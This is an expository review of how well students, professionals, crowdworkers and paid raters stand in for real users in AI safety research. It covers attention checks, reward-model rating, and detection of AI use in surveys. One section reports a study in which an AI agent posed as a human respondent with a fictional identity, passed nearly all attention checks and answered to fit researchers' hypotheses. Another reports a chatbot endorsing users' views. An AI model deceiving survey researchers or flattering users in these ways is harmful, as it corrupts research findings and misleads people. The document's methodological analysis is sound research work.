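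The same carelessness shrinks measured treatment effects. If a warning cuts reliance on a chatbot by 10 points among people who read it, and 30% of participants don't read it, the measured effect is 7 points. Before deciding that a warning works better on students than on the public, researchers should check how consistently each group answered, for example by repeating a few questions, and how much each group was paid. The Caltech students earned about $29 for the survey, and the other two groups earned just over $10. Snowberg and Yariv acknowledge that they don't know whether students paid the lower rate would have answered as consistently.

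### Attitudes and long-term use

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks in which people made decisions about small amounts of money. It has little bearing on Sears's concern about unsettled attitudes, because nobody tried to change the participants' minds. In a study of whether a chatbot can persuade people, how settled their opinions are could easily moderate the effect, as it did in Druckman and Kam's simulations.

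Older reviews, which focused less on economic games, found students to be less reliable stand-ins. Frigau and colleagues cite a 1986 review by Gordon and co-authors, which covered 32 studies that ran identical experiments on students and non-students. The two groups' results differed strongly in 12 of them. Belot and colleagues cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Robert Peterson, which found that the size of treatment effects differed significantly between student and non-student samples. Peterson also found that students resemble one another more than non-students do, which makes it harder to learn which kinds of people respond differently to a treatment.

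The games are also weak evidence of what people do after months with a product. In repeated surveys at Caltech, students' investment choices were nearly identical in 2013 and 2015, but their giving fell a great deal. Students who joined the survey later were less generous too, and Snowberg and Yariv think that some of the change came from contact with other students. A researcher would have found Caltech students about as generous as Mechanical Turk workers in 2013, but about half as generous by 2015. Habits of checking or trusting a chatbot could also change over time, and a one-hour study would miss the change whether its participants were students or a representative sample of the public.

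## Using non-experts in place of professionals

Economists, political scientists and security researchers have tested whether non-experts can stand in for professionals by giving both groups the same task. The non-experts matched the professionals more closely than their lack of training and practice would suggest, although some of the agreement comes from tasks that made little use of what the professionals knew.

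### Economics experiments

*Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014) counts 13 papers that tested economic theories on both undergraduates and people with relevant experience, such as auditors, fishermen and bank employees. In nine of them, the professionals behaved much like the students. Where the groups differed, the professionals were further from the theory's predictions more often than they were closer to them.

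Fréchette doubts that this means professionals are less sophisticated. He thinks they often behave as if they were still at work. In a 1985 experiment by Peggy Burns, nine wool buyers and nine students bid in auctions for identical goods. Prices fell sharply during each auction, so bidders could earn more by waiting. The students learned this and earned much more than the buyers, seven of whom said they hadn't noticed the pattern. Real wool varies in quality, so the buyers were used to ignoring price changes within a day. The students also had a different incentive, because they had to write an essay about the experiment for 10% of their grade. But when Burns changed the level of demand, both groups adjusted their bids in the expected direction.

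Realistic wording can help professionals make use of habits from work. David Cooper and colleagues had Chinese students and textile managers play a game about production targets, in which productive firms could gain by hiding how productive they were. Some sessions used neutral terms and others described firms and contracts. The realistic wording brought managers closer to the theory's prediction, especially when they played the planners who set the targets. It made less difference to students. An experiment that used only neutral terms would therefore have underestimated how closely managers could match the prediction.

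### Two experiments with traders

Two experiments compared workers from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade with University of Maryland students. The students responded less than the traders to what the researchers varied in one experiment, and more in the other.

*Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2002) studied a bias that combines a strong dislike of losses with checking investments too often. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units and could bet any part of them, with a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times their bet and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Half of the participants bet and saw the result every round, while the other half placed the same bet on three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

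Suppose a person gives losses $\delta$ times as much weight as gains. A single one-unit bet is attractive if

$$\tfrac13(2.5)-\tfrac23\delta>0,\quad\text{so}\quad \delta<1.25$$

Over three rounds, gains and losses partly cancel out, and the person comes out behind only by losing all three, which happens 8 times in 27. The combined bet is attractive if

$$\tfrac{1}{27}(7.5)+\tfrac{6}{27}(4)+\tfrac{12}{27}(0.5)-\tfrac{8}{27}(3\delta)>0,\quad\text{so}\quad \delta<1.56$$

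Somebody with a $\delta$ of 1.4 would therefore refuse the bet one round at a time but accept it in blocks of three. Haigh and List expected experience to weaken this bias, but the 54 traders showed more of it than the 64 students:

| Average bet, out of 100 units | Result after each round | Result after three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45.6 | 74.3 | 28.7 |
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |

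The students showed an effect in the same direction as the traders, but less than half as large. The stakes probably don't explain the gap, since Haigh and List paid traders four times as much per unit to allow for their higher earnings. Traders' own choices in a laboratory market help predict their real trades but don't fully capture them. Iqbal, Islam and colleagues found this in *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions* by matching retail traders' laboratory choices to two years of their stock market transactions.

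For the other experiment, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, asked when people follow a crowd. A die roll selected one of two urns. In the simpler version, urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held the reverse. Players took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and guess the urn aloud. Suppose the first two players guess A and the third draws a *b*. If the earlier guesses reflect the balls those players drew, the probability of urn A is

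$$\frac{(2/3)^2(1/3)}{(2/3)^2(1/3)+(1/3)^2(2/3)}=\frac23$$

The third player should therefore guess A despite drawing a *b*, and so should every later player. This is an information cascade. If the first two draws were misleading, the whole group can settle on the wrong urn.

By this standard, the 54 students did better than the 55 traders, making the correct choice in 81% of decisions compared with 75%. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they guessed the urn correctly. The standard assumes that earlier players made no mistakes, and the traders had good reason to doubt that. After allowing for the errors that people actually made, Alevy and colleagues estimated that the probability of urn A was only 51% when the third trader chose, so ignoring the crowd was almost as good as following it. Traders were also more likely to join a cascade when the players before them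 had a good record. In a version with less informative draws, 12% of the traders' cascade decisions were wrong, compared with 25% of the students'.

Alevy and colleagues also varied whether players earned money for correct guesses or lost it for incorrect ones. With the less informative draws, students chose correctly 68% of the time when playing for gains and 76% when trying to avoid losses. The traders' figures were 71% and 68%, which did not differ significantly. A study of students alone would have suggested an effect that the traders didn't show. So no standard correction turns a student result into a trader result, even for the same trading floor and the same university.

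### Political elites and the public

Joshua Kertzer made a much broader comparison, using existing experiments on both ordinary people and elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the effect differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons, after correction for the number of tests.

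This is weaker support for using the public than it seems, because Guntermann and Lenz found that most of the treatments had no clear effect on anyone, and a treatment that affects neither group can't show a difference between them. Only 28 of the effects they analysed were statistically significant among the public, and elites responded differently in 43% of those. Of the 30 effects that were significant among elites, 63% differed from the effect on the public. These percentages may be too high, because selecting significant results tends to select overestimates, particularly when samples are small. Still, they are more relevant than the original 12% to a researcher who expects an intervention to work.

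Kertzer also compared the two groups' foreign policy attitudes in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between their answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic traits. In an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps to "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise. A lay sample that resembles a profession in traits such as age and education may therefore be a better stand-in than a sample of the general public. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the two groups support policies at the same level, since the correlation would be perfect even if elites' support for every policy were 20 points higher than the public's.

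### Password storage

The closest parallel to safety work comes from experiments on whether programmers store users' passwords securely. This means keeping passwords only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, so that someone who steals the database can't simply read them. Like supervising an AI system, the task takes specialised knowledge, and mistakes harm people who didn't make them.

*If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) describes the original experiments, in which 40 computer science students wrote the code for registering users on a social network. None of the 20 students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 who were told to store them securely, 12 did. Across both groups, 28 students failed to store the passwords securely, and 15 of them said they would have done so for a real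 employer.

The researchers tested that excuse by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance developers. Only one said he had suspected a study, and they excluded him from the statistics. The freelancers' work was still about as secure as the students', and, as with the students, asking for security made a significant difference. Some freelancers encoded passwords in Base64, which anyone can reverse. According to *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, 17 freelancers delivered secure code and 25 did not. This isn't directly comparable with the students' 12 out of 40, because the supposed start-up asked freelancers who had left passwords readable to fix the problem.

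*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) adds a sample of 36 developers employed by companies. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, so the students' success rate would have underestimated theirs. But asking for security helped in all three samples, and a framework with built-in support for password storage helped students and company developers, the two groups that tried it. Naiakshina concludes that students may be suitable for studying how to improve security, rather than which developers perform best. That is reasonable for the direction of an effect, but it doesn't show that asking would raise company developers' success rate by 60 percentage points, as it did for students.

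### Why professionals differ

Professionals might perform differently from non-experts most obviously because they know more, but knowledge often helps only with a narrow range of tasks. Fréchette describes studies that tested chess players on the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the end should stop immediately. In one study, grandmasters who moved first always stopped immediately. In another, no grandmaster did, although 60% of the chess players reasoned correctly in a different game that tested the same skill more directly. Chess also involves thinking ahead, but that did not make chess players reliable experts at the centipede game.

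Some apparent expertise is also easy to acquire. People tend to demand more for an object they own than they would pay for it, but List found no sign of this among people who traded collectibles at least 11 times a month. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard later eliminated the effect in the laboratory by making participants trade three times. If professionals differ from non-experts only because they know how a procedure works, a short training session may make non-experts adequate stand-ins.

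Professions also attract and keep particular kinds of people, so professionals can differ from one another as well as from the public. Among 28 of the Chicago traders who gave details of their work, those who held investments overnight were much less likely to join a cascade than day traders. A researcher who studied only one kind of trader could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Some of a professional's success comes from the workplace. In a bidding experiment, construction executives with at least 20 years of experience suffered from the "winner's curse" as often as students did. This is the tendency for the most optimistic bidder to win a contract and then lose money on it. Douglas Dyer and John Kagel interviewed executives to find out how they stayed in business, and learned that the industry had arrangements that reduced the problem. The experiment had removed those arrangements,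 so it provided little evidence of how often such firms lose money.

Accountability could also matter, since professionals may be more careful when they have to answer for mistakes. None of these experiments randomly varied accountability. The freelancers did no better than students even though they believed a client would use their code, and offering them €200 rather than €100 had no detectable effect. But a freelancer on a one-off job has less at stake than a physician who could lose a licence.

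### Checks before replacing professionals

Suppose researchers want to know whether highlighting suspicious lines helps professional reviewers find security flaws in computer code, and are considering recruiting students instead. They should first check whether the task uses the professionals' knowledge by having a few people from each group try it without highlights. If the professionals do no better than the students, the task may not test what makes them good at their job, and similar results from the two groups would be little evidence that students can stand in for professionals.

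An effect measured on students may not carry over to professionals who do much better unaided. Similarly, a warning that halves reliance on a chatbot's wrong answers does less for daily users than for novices. Suppose students find 30% of flaws unaided and professionals find 80%. If the highlights mark a random half of the flaws and everyone finds the marked ones, students gain 35 percentage points and professionals only 10. If the highlights mark mainly obvious flaws, professionals gain even less.

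Researchers should also list the parts of the real job that the study leaves out. Reviewers can normally run the code, look up its history or question its author, and removing these options could hurt professionals more than non-experts because professionals know how to use them. The list should also cover incentives, including who finds out when a reviewer misses a flaw. Asking a few professionals afterwards what they had assumed can reveal problems that don't show up in their scores, as it did with the wool buyers.

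Researchers need to check their scoring in a similar way. If a reviewer rejects sound code because it has no tests, they may count that as an error, even though an employer would consider it good judgement. The traders looked worse than students on a measure that assumed everyone before them had reasoned perfectly.

A small professional sample can expose these problems, but it can't show that an effect is the same size in both groups. With 400 students and 40 professionals, each split evenly between two conditions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups' effects is about

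$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{200}+\frac{2}{20}}\approx0.65$$

standard deviations. If the highlights improved students' scores by 0.3 standard deviations and did nothing for professionals, the study would probably find no significant difference between them.

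## Recruiting crowdworkers and checking who answered

Researchers who want neither students nor professionals usually recruit crowdworkers. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, collected 800 survey responses on Mechanical Turk (MTurk) in two hours and another 800 on Prolific in two and a half. Several groups have given crowdworkers and national samples the same questions or experiments, and found that crowdworkers matched the national samples much more closely on the effects of experimental treatments than on overall levels, such as the share of people who gave a particular answer.

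### How well crowd samples reproduce national results

In *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (2018), Alexander Coppock repeated 12 survey experiments on MTurk that other researchers had run on random samples of the public. Most tested whether giving people information about an issue such as gun control or immigration, or describing it differently, changed their opinions. Across 40 comparisons, the correlation between the original effects and the MTurk effects was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were significant originally, 18 were significant on MTurk, all in the same direction. Kevin Mullinix and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.75 in a similar exercise with 20 experiments. But Krupnikov and Levine found a correlation of only 0.41 for treatments they expected to affect some groups more than others.

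Druckman and Kam's simulations suggest that such different samples could give the same average effect if everyone responds in much the same way, or if differences in how people respond are unrelated to who joins MTurk. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, tested these explanations on 27 pairs of experiments by splitting participants by age, education, gender, race, party and ideology. Within each experiment, most groups' effects were close to the average, and the groups with the largest effects in the national sample were generally not those with the largest effects on MTurk. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the samples matched mainly because everyone responded in much the same way.

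This is reassuring for a study of a short persuasive text. It is less reassuring for a study of chatbot warnings, because experience with AI could easily moderate the effect and none of the traits compared measures it. Krupnikov and Levine's 0.41 may be more relevant there.

Crowdworker samples are much less reliable for estimating how common something is in the population than for running experiments. In *Similarities and Differences in Tobacco Control Research Findings* (2019), an MTurk sample gave usable experimental results, but 21 of its 22 estimates of tobacco use differed from those of a random sample.

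Security and privacy surveys are closer to AI safety, since they ask ordinary people about technology they use but may not understand. In *How Well Do My Results Generalize?*, Redmiles, Kross and colleagues (2017) compared surveys from 2013 to 2017 and found that MTurk workers who were under 50 or had some college education answered much like similar members of the public. They suspected that the remaining differences came from internet skill rather than demographics.

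Tang and colleagues tried to repeat this result in February 2022, using 30 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to a national sample of 4,272 people in 2019. They measured the gap between two sets of answers by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|P_i-Q_i|$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of each sample giving answer $i$. On one knowledge question, 62.6% of the Pew sample answered correctly, 9.3% incorrectly and 28.2% were unsure. The figures for a Prolific sample were 86.6%, 2.8% and 10.6%, so the distance was 0.24. Roughly speaking, a quarter of the people in one sample would have had to change their answers to match the other. The average distances from the Pew sample were:

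| Type of question | MTurk | MTurk, cleaned and weighted | Prolific "representative" sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media use and other behaviour | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Experiences | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Knowledge | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Perceptions | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Beliefs about rights | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Tang and colleagues did not reproduce the earlier result for MTurk, even after they restricted the sample to the same groups, removed low-quality responses and weighted the rest. Prolific users gave fairly typical answers about their experiences and opinions, but not about what they knew or did. Some of the gap in social media use may be due to the two and a half years between the surveys. On knowledge questions, MTurk workers were more likely than the public to be wrong, while Prolific users were more likely to be right. A survey of whether people know that chatbots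 invent references could therefore make the public look better or worse informed than it is, depending on where the researchers recruited.

Surveys about AI itself have similar problems. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the same questionnaire, given in late 2024 to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 people from commercial panels, who matched the census more closely. The samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. In the Prolific sample, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% in the other. Prolific users were also more likely to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%).

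That difference in experience didn't explain the gap in attitudes. People with more exposure to AI tended to show more moral concern for it, yet the Prolific sample had more exposure and less concern. Pauketat and colleagues doubt that adjusting for demographics or recruiting only people with little exposure to AI would make Prolific results match those of the commercial panels. The panels are an imperfect benchmark, since their members also sign up to answer surveys.

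### Platform, quotas and pay

Choosing a good platform can improve a sample more than cleaning the data afterwards. In Tang and colleagues' survey, raw Prolific answers were closer to the public's (average distance 0.13) than cleaned and weighted MTurk answers (0.17). Andrew Gordon and colleagues, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Platforms with their own panels of members gave better data than marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. The platforms with panels charged more but cost less per usable response. Prolific, which has its own panel, funded the study and employs Gordon, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, but Tang and colleagues' results also favour Prolific over MTurk.

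Quotas guard against a sample that is badly skewed on the traits they cover, but they can give false confidence, because a sample sold as representative is representative only on those traits. Prolific's representative-sample option set quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, but 53% of Tang and colleagues' sample were college graduates, compared with 30% of the public. That sample cost $2,784 and took 49 hours to fill. A sample balanced only by gender cost $1,600, and its average distance from the Pew answers was barely larger, at 0.14. Researchers studying a chatbot may do better to spend the money on quotas for a trait that could moderate the effect, such as how long people have used chatbots.

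Researchers usually set pay by running a small pilot to see how long the task takes. Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju (2023), in *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, admit they have underestimated the right price themselves, and found that researchers don't often make up the difference with bonuses. Underpaying is unfair and gives workers a reason to rush. But generous pay, such as a bonus for every correct answer, may make participants check a chatbot's claims more carefully than its real users do, which is a problem if the study measures how often people check.

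### Screening and repeat participants

On MTurk, researchers commonly admit only workers with an approval rating above 95% and a minimum number of completed tasks. This filter is meant to keep out careless people and fraudsters, but Tang and colleagues used one like it and still found that 39% of responses failed a simple check. The filter also selects for experienced workers.

Screening questions have a different weakness, because people may lie to qualify for paid work. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman and colleagues on MTurk accounts with a history of bad data. The accounts belonged to people, though many researchers had assumed they were bots. When Litman's team showed the owners pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, 96% used the Indian names,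 and video interviews confirmed that they were human. They also said yes more often than no, perhaps to get into more studies.

One precaution is to ask respondents about something impossible, such as a meal at a restaurant that does not exist. This might have helped in the AI attitudes survey, where 32% of the Prolific sample said they had read a book about the ethics or moral status of AI, which seems improbably high.

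Even honest workers may have taken part before. In *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) posted versions of a text classification task as separate jobs on the platform Figure Eight. 38% of workers were returning participants, who worked faster than before but no more accurately. If more of them had ended up in one version than another, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of practice for an effect of the design. Separate jobs also let workers choose their own condition, so assignment is not random. The time of recruitment mattered too, because workers in different countries are awake at different times. When the researchers ran one condition twice, using only new workers, the decision time fell from 24 seconds to 14.

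To avoid these problems, Ramírez and colleagues used a server to assign each arriving worker to a condition at random and turn away anyone who had taken part before. They also recommend spreading recruitment over different hours and weeks.

A server can't detect whether a worker has seen the same materials in somebody else's study. This is quite likely on MTurk. The most active workers there take so many of the available tasks that researchers have estimated the effective population at about 7,000, and Coppock notes that workers often complete dozens of academic surveys in a week. In AI safety research, if one team tells a worker that it planted errors in a chatbot's answers, that worker may look for planted errors in the next study. Researchers can write new materials, ask participants at the end whether they recognised anything, and compare those who did with those who didn't.

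### Attention checks, exclusions and reporting

Attention checks are questions that only a careless person should get wrong, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". They are meant to catch inattention, which shrinks the effects a study measures. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) repeated earlier survey experiments online during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The effects generally went in the same direction but averaged 73% of their earlier size, possibly because respondents were paying less attention.

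The most useful check Tang and colleagues tried asked participants to define digital privacy in their own words. It exposed nonsense and copied text in 39% of MTurk responses but in less than 1% on Prolific. Their "strongly agree" question did little to improve the MTurk data. Half of the participants also had to complete a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, and nobody failed. No check noticeably improved the Prolific data, and Tang and colleagues advise against using these checks on that platform.

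Removing people who fail an attention check can bias a study's estimate of how real users will respond. If 30% of participants don't read a chatbot's warning, the measured effect might be 7 points with everyone included and 10 with the non-readers removed. The 10-point estimate is better for testing whether the wording works, but the 7-point estimate better predicts the warning's effect after release if the chatbot's users skim as much as the crowdworkers did.

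Checks that decide who stays in a study should come before random assignment. If one group sees a warning before the check, the warning may make them read more carefully and pass. Some careless people would then stay in the warning group while similar people were excluded from the comparison group, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

Researchers should also write down their exclusion rules before collecting data. If each of three checks can be applied or skipped, there are eight possible samples, and researchers may be tempted to choose the one with the most interesting result. Exclusion rules can completely change a conclusion. In 2022, Margaret Webb and June Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans. Christine Cuskley and Justin Sulik objected that Webb and Tangney had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated failed attention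 checks as evidence of bots, although people fail such checks at similar rates.

Readers can judge these choices only if papers report them. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) analyses 171 experiments and provides a checklist covering the recruiter, experimental design, workers, task, quality control and outcome. Earlier reviews had found that most papers left out details such as worker qualifications and the grounds for rejecting work. A safety study should also report how many people were excluded from each condition and the result with nobody excluded. AI use by respondents and researchers gives papers more to disclose. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, developed a disclosure tool alongside their report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research.

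### When the worker uses a model or is one

Crowdworkers began using language models for written tasks soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of MTurk workers used an LLM when asked to summarise research abstracts. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, another crowdwork platform, in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used a model, but some of the answers obviously came from one.

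Crowdworkers' unauthorized use of chatbots is a nuisance in most surveys, but it can undermine an experiment on the effect of AI. Suppose a chatbot raises people's scores on a task by 20 points, and 30% of the group that isn't supposed to have a chatbot uses one anyway. The measured effect will be 14 points. A misuse study with this problem would understate how much the model helps. In an oversight study, people might get credit for catching errors that another model had caught for them.

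Westwood built an AI agent that completed whole surveys by itself, using a fictional identity and a memory of its previous answers. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly. A group of such agents could therefore create an effect that does not exist, whereas careless respondents usually weaken a real one.

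Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued in *Reply to Westwood*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected, that Westwood had demonstrated much less than his title implied. An agent that completes a survey when given the link still has to get onto a platform, keep up a believable account and avoid checks that compare behaviour across many surveys. Two of the reply's authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but their point is still useful, because an agent's ability to pass a survey doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys.

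Two groups have tried to measure that. Gordon and colleagues flagged 11% to 16% of MTurk responses as the work of agents, and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses were so poor that they looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. In a pilot, the detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not given them access to the detector.

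The second measurement is less reassuring. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that between 6% and 41% of participants failed their tests for AI, depending on the platform. Prolific had a rate of about 6%, CloudResearch 10% and MTurk 40%. But 2.4% of people whom they tested in person failed as well. If the tests catch every agent and are wrong about 2.4% of humans online too, the share of agents on Prolific is about

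$$\frac{0.06-0.024}{1-0.024}\approx0.037$$

In a study of 800 people, that would be about 30 agents, compared with at most 8 at Gordon and colleagues' rate. The true number could be lower if people are more distracted at home than in person, because more of them would then fail by mistake.

Even if agents make up only 4% of a sample, they could badly distort a study of a rare harm. Suppose 2% of real participants would follow a chatbot's dangerous advice. If every agent says it would follow the advice, the measured rate will be nearly 6%. If every agent refuses, the rate will be 1.9%, which is a much smaller error.

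MTurk and Prolific both forbid participants to use AI, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, which advises researchers to design tasks that make using it difficult or unattractive. Researchers can also choose a platform that verifies its members' identities and follows their behaviour over time. Because relying on one sign is risky, they can combine several kinds of evidence before excluding anyone. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* comes from a team that suspected bots in its own Prolific data because of patterns in response times. The team now accepts that those patterns were not sufficient evidence, but still considers such studies vulnerable. Westwood has suggested returning to student samples and recruiting people by postal address. Both would be slower, and student samples would bring back the problems that led many researchers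 to use crowdworkers.

### How attentive crowdworkers differ from deployed users

A crowdworker who is human, honest and attentive still uses a chatbot for different reasons than people who use a deployed one. The high correlations between MTurk and national samples don't measure this difference, because both groups answered the same survey questions for researchers. Coppock and colleagues state explicitly that they changed the people and kept the treatments, outcomes and setting the same.

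The most important difference between crowdworkers and real users is that researchers usually assign crowdworkers a goal. Bean and colleagues gave their participants a written description of symptoms. Someone who is actually ill has to notice their symptoms and decide which to mention, but can also answer follow-up questions that the written case does not cover. An assigned goal also fixes what people ask about. If a chatbot is most dangerous when people ask for reassurance about a decision they have already made, a study that assigns neutral questions may miss the problem.

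Crowdworkers also have no personal stake in the answer. They may accept bad advice because being wrong has no consequences for them, or reject it easily because they don't want it to be true. Without more evidence, a researcher can't tell whether the study overstates or understates the risk.

Most sessions are too short for the chatbot's novelty to wear off or for participants to form habits. A short study could therefore overestimate the benefit of a warning that regular users stop noticing, and miss harms that develop slowly, such as dependence on the chatbot.

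Finally, crowdworkers get paid for finishing, so they stay in conversations that a frustrated user would leave, and they stop as soon as they have met the requirements, even where an absorbed user might continue for hours. This affects measures such as conversation length and the share of people who get an answer.

Researchers can reduce some of these differences without access to a company's users. They can recruit crowdworkers who already use the chatbot, let them ask their own questions, pay them in full even if they leave early, and invite them back over several weeks. To learn whether assigned goals matter, they can randomly assign half of the participants to bring their own question and give the other half a written one, then test the warning in both groups. Random assignment matters because people who would choose to discuss their own debts or symptoms with a chatbot may differ from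 people who would not. The researchers would also have to protect participants from bad advice about real problems.

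## Using paid raters to judge what users want

AI developers use paid raters' judgements to decide how a chatbot behaves towards everyone, so a small group can stand in for hundreds of millions of users.

### From a rating to a reward

After a language model has learned from a large amount of text and from example replies, developers show raters two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. The common Bradley–Terry method chooses the scores $r$ so that, for replies A and B,

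$$P(\text{a rater prefers A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The chatbot then writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. This stage is called reinforcement learning.

Suppose a person in debt asks a chatbot about taking out another loan. Reply A is reassuring, and reply B recommends seeing a debt counsellor. If 70% of the raters prefer B, the reward model will score B higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. If 60% of the chatbot's users would prefer A, a reward model trained on their choices would score A higher by 0.41. Either way, training pushes the chatbot towards one kind of reply for everyone, including the people who preferred the other.

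Developers also choose which messages raters see, what guidelines they follow and how much their ratings count. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model for Meta's chatbot on two scores. A helpfulness score based on annotators' comparisons had a weight of 0.7, and a safety score based on other annotators' judgements of harmful replies had a weight of 0.3.

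Developers often ask several raters to mark a conversation as safe or unsafe, then use the majority answer to train or test a model. Most such tasks use only three to five raters per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023).

### How ratings depend on the raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, held with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four models, and continued with their favourite. The models are now old, but the changes in their ranking between groups of raters are still informative. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this could be chance, since even random samples of 100 people gave noisy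 rankings. Participants also chose what to talk about, so a model could rank lower in one region because people there asked about subjects it handled badly.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a panel choose one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels of 10 to 100 people, found each panel's highest-rated model, and calculated how well it suited the wider sample. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. In the US, panels of 100 white people chose models that the whole sample rated higher on average than those chosen by representative panels, but that left non-white participants worse off. Whichever model a panel chose, many people preferred another. The most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time, although participants compared it with at most three others.

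Aroyo and colleagues had 104 US raters, far more than usual, judge each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The raters' majority verdict differed from the experts' label on 34% of conversations. In 30% (about 105 conversations), the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority of raters chose "safe"; the reverse happened in 4%.

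A developer relying on crowdworkers would therefore have missed many conversations that its own experts considered unsafe. But these experts wrote the rating guidelines, and the safety questions covered political statements and brand promotion as well as serious harm. So some of the gap may reflect company policy rather than danger to users.

In *What Users Cannot See*, a more recent study of emotional support, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. The researchers studied endorsement, which mainly meant agreeing with the writer about what had happened and who was at fault. Two raters with clinical training agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the Prolific raters, about three per reply, caught only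 18 of them.

The model endorsed people's views more when playing a friend than when playing a therapist, but the Prolific raters rated the two roles about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). A developer looking only at helpfulness ratings would therefore have missed the difference in endorsement.

The 60% detection rate is uncertain because it is based on only 30 instances and because the clinical raters often disagreed with each other about endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the average lay rating and the average clinical rating was similar, at 0.41, but averaging makes agreement look better by cancelling out individual errors.

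The choice of raters also matters when developers check an automated judge against human ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one language model's scores for a set of summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on which article was being summarised, so they would have been little help in choosing the best system.

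### Separating noise from disagreement

Raters can disagree because they are careless or because they hold different views. Suppose ten raters judge 20 chatbot jokes about a religion that two of them practise. In one case, those two find every joke offensive and the other eight find none offensive. In the other case, nobody is offended, but each rater clicks the wrong button 20% of the time.

| | Jokes marked offensive by each religious rater | Jokes marked offensive by each other rater | Average vote per joke | Majority label |
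|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real disagreement | 20 | 0 | 8 to 2 | Inoffensive |
| Careless clicking | about 4 | about 4 | 8 to 2 | Nearly always inoffensive |

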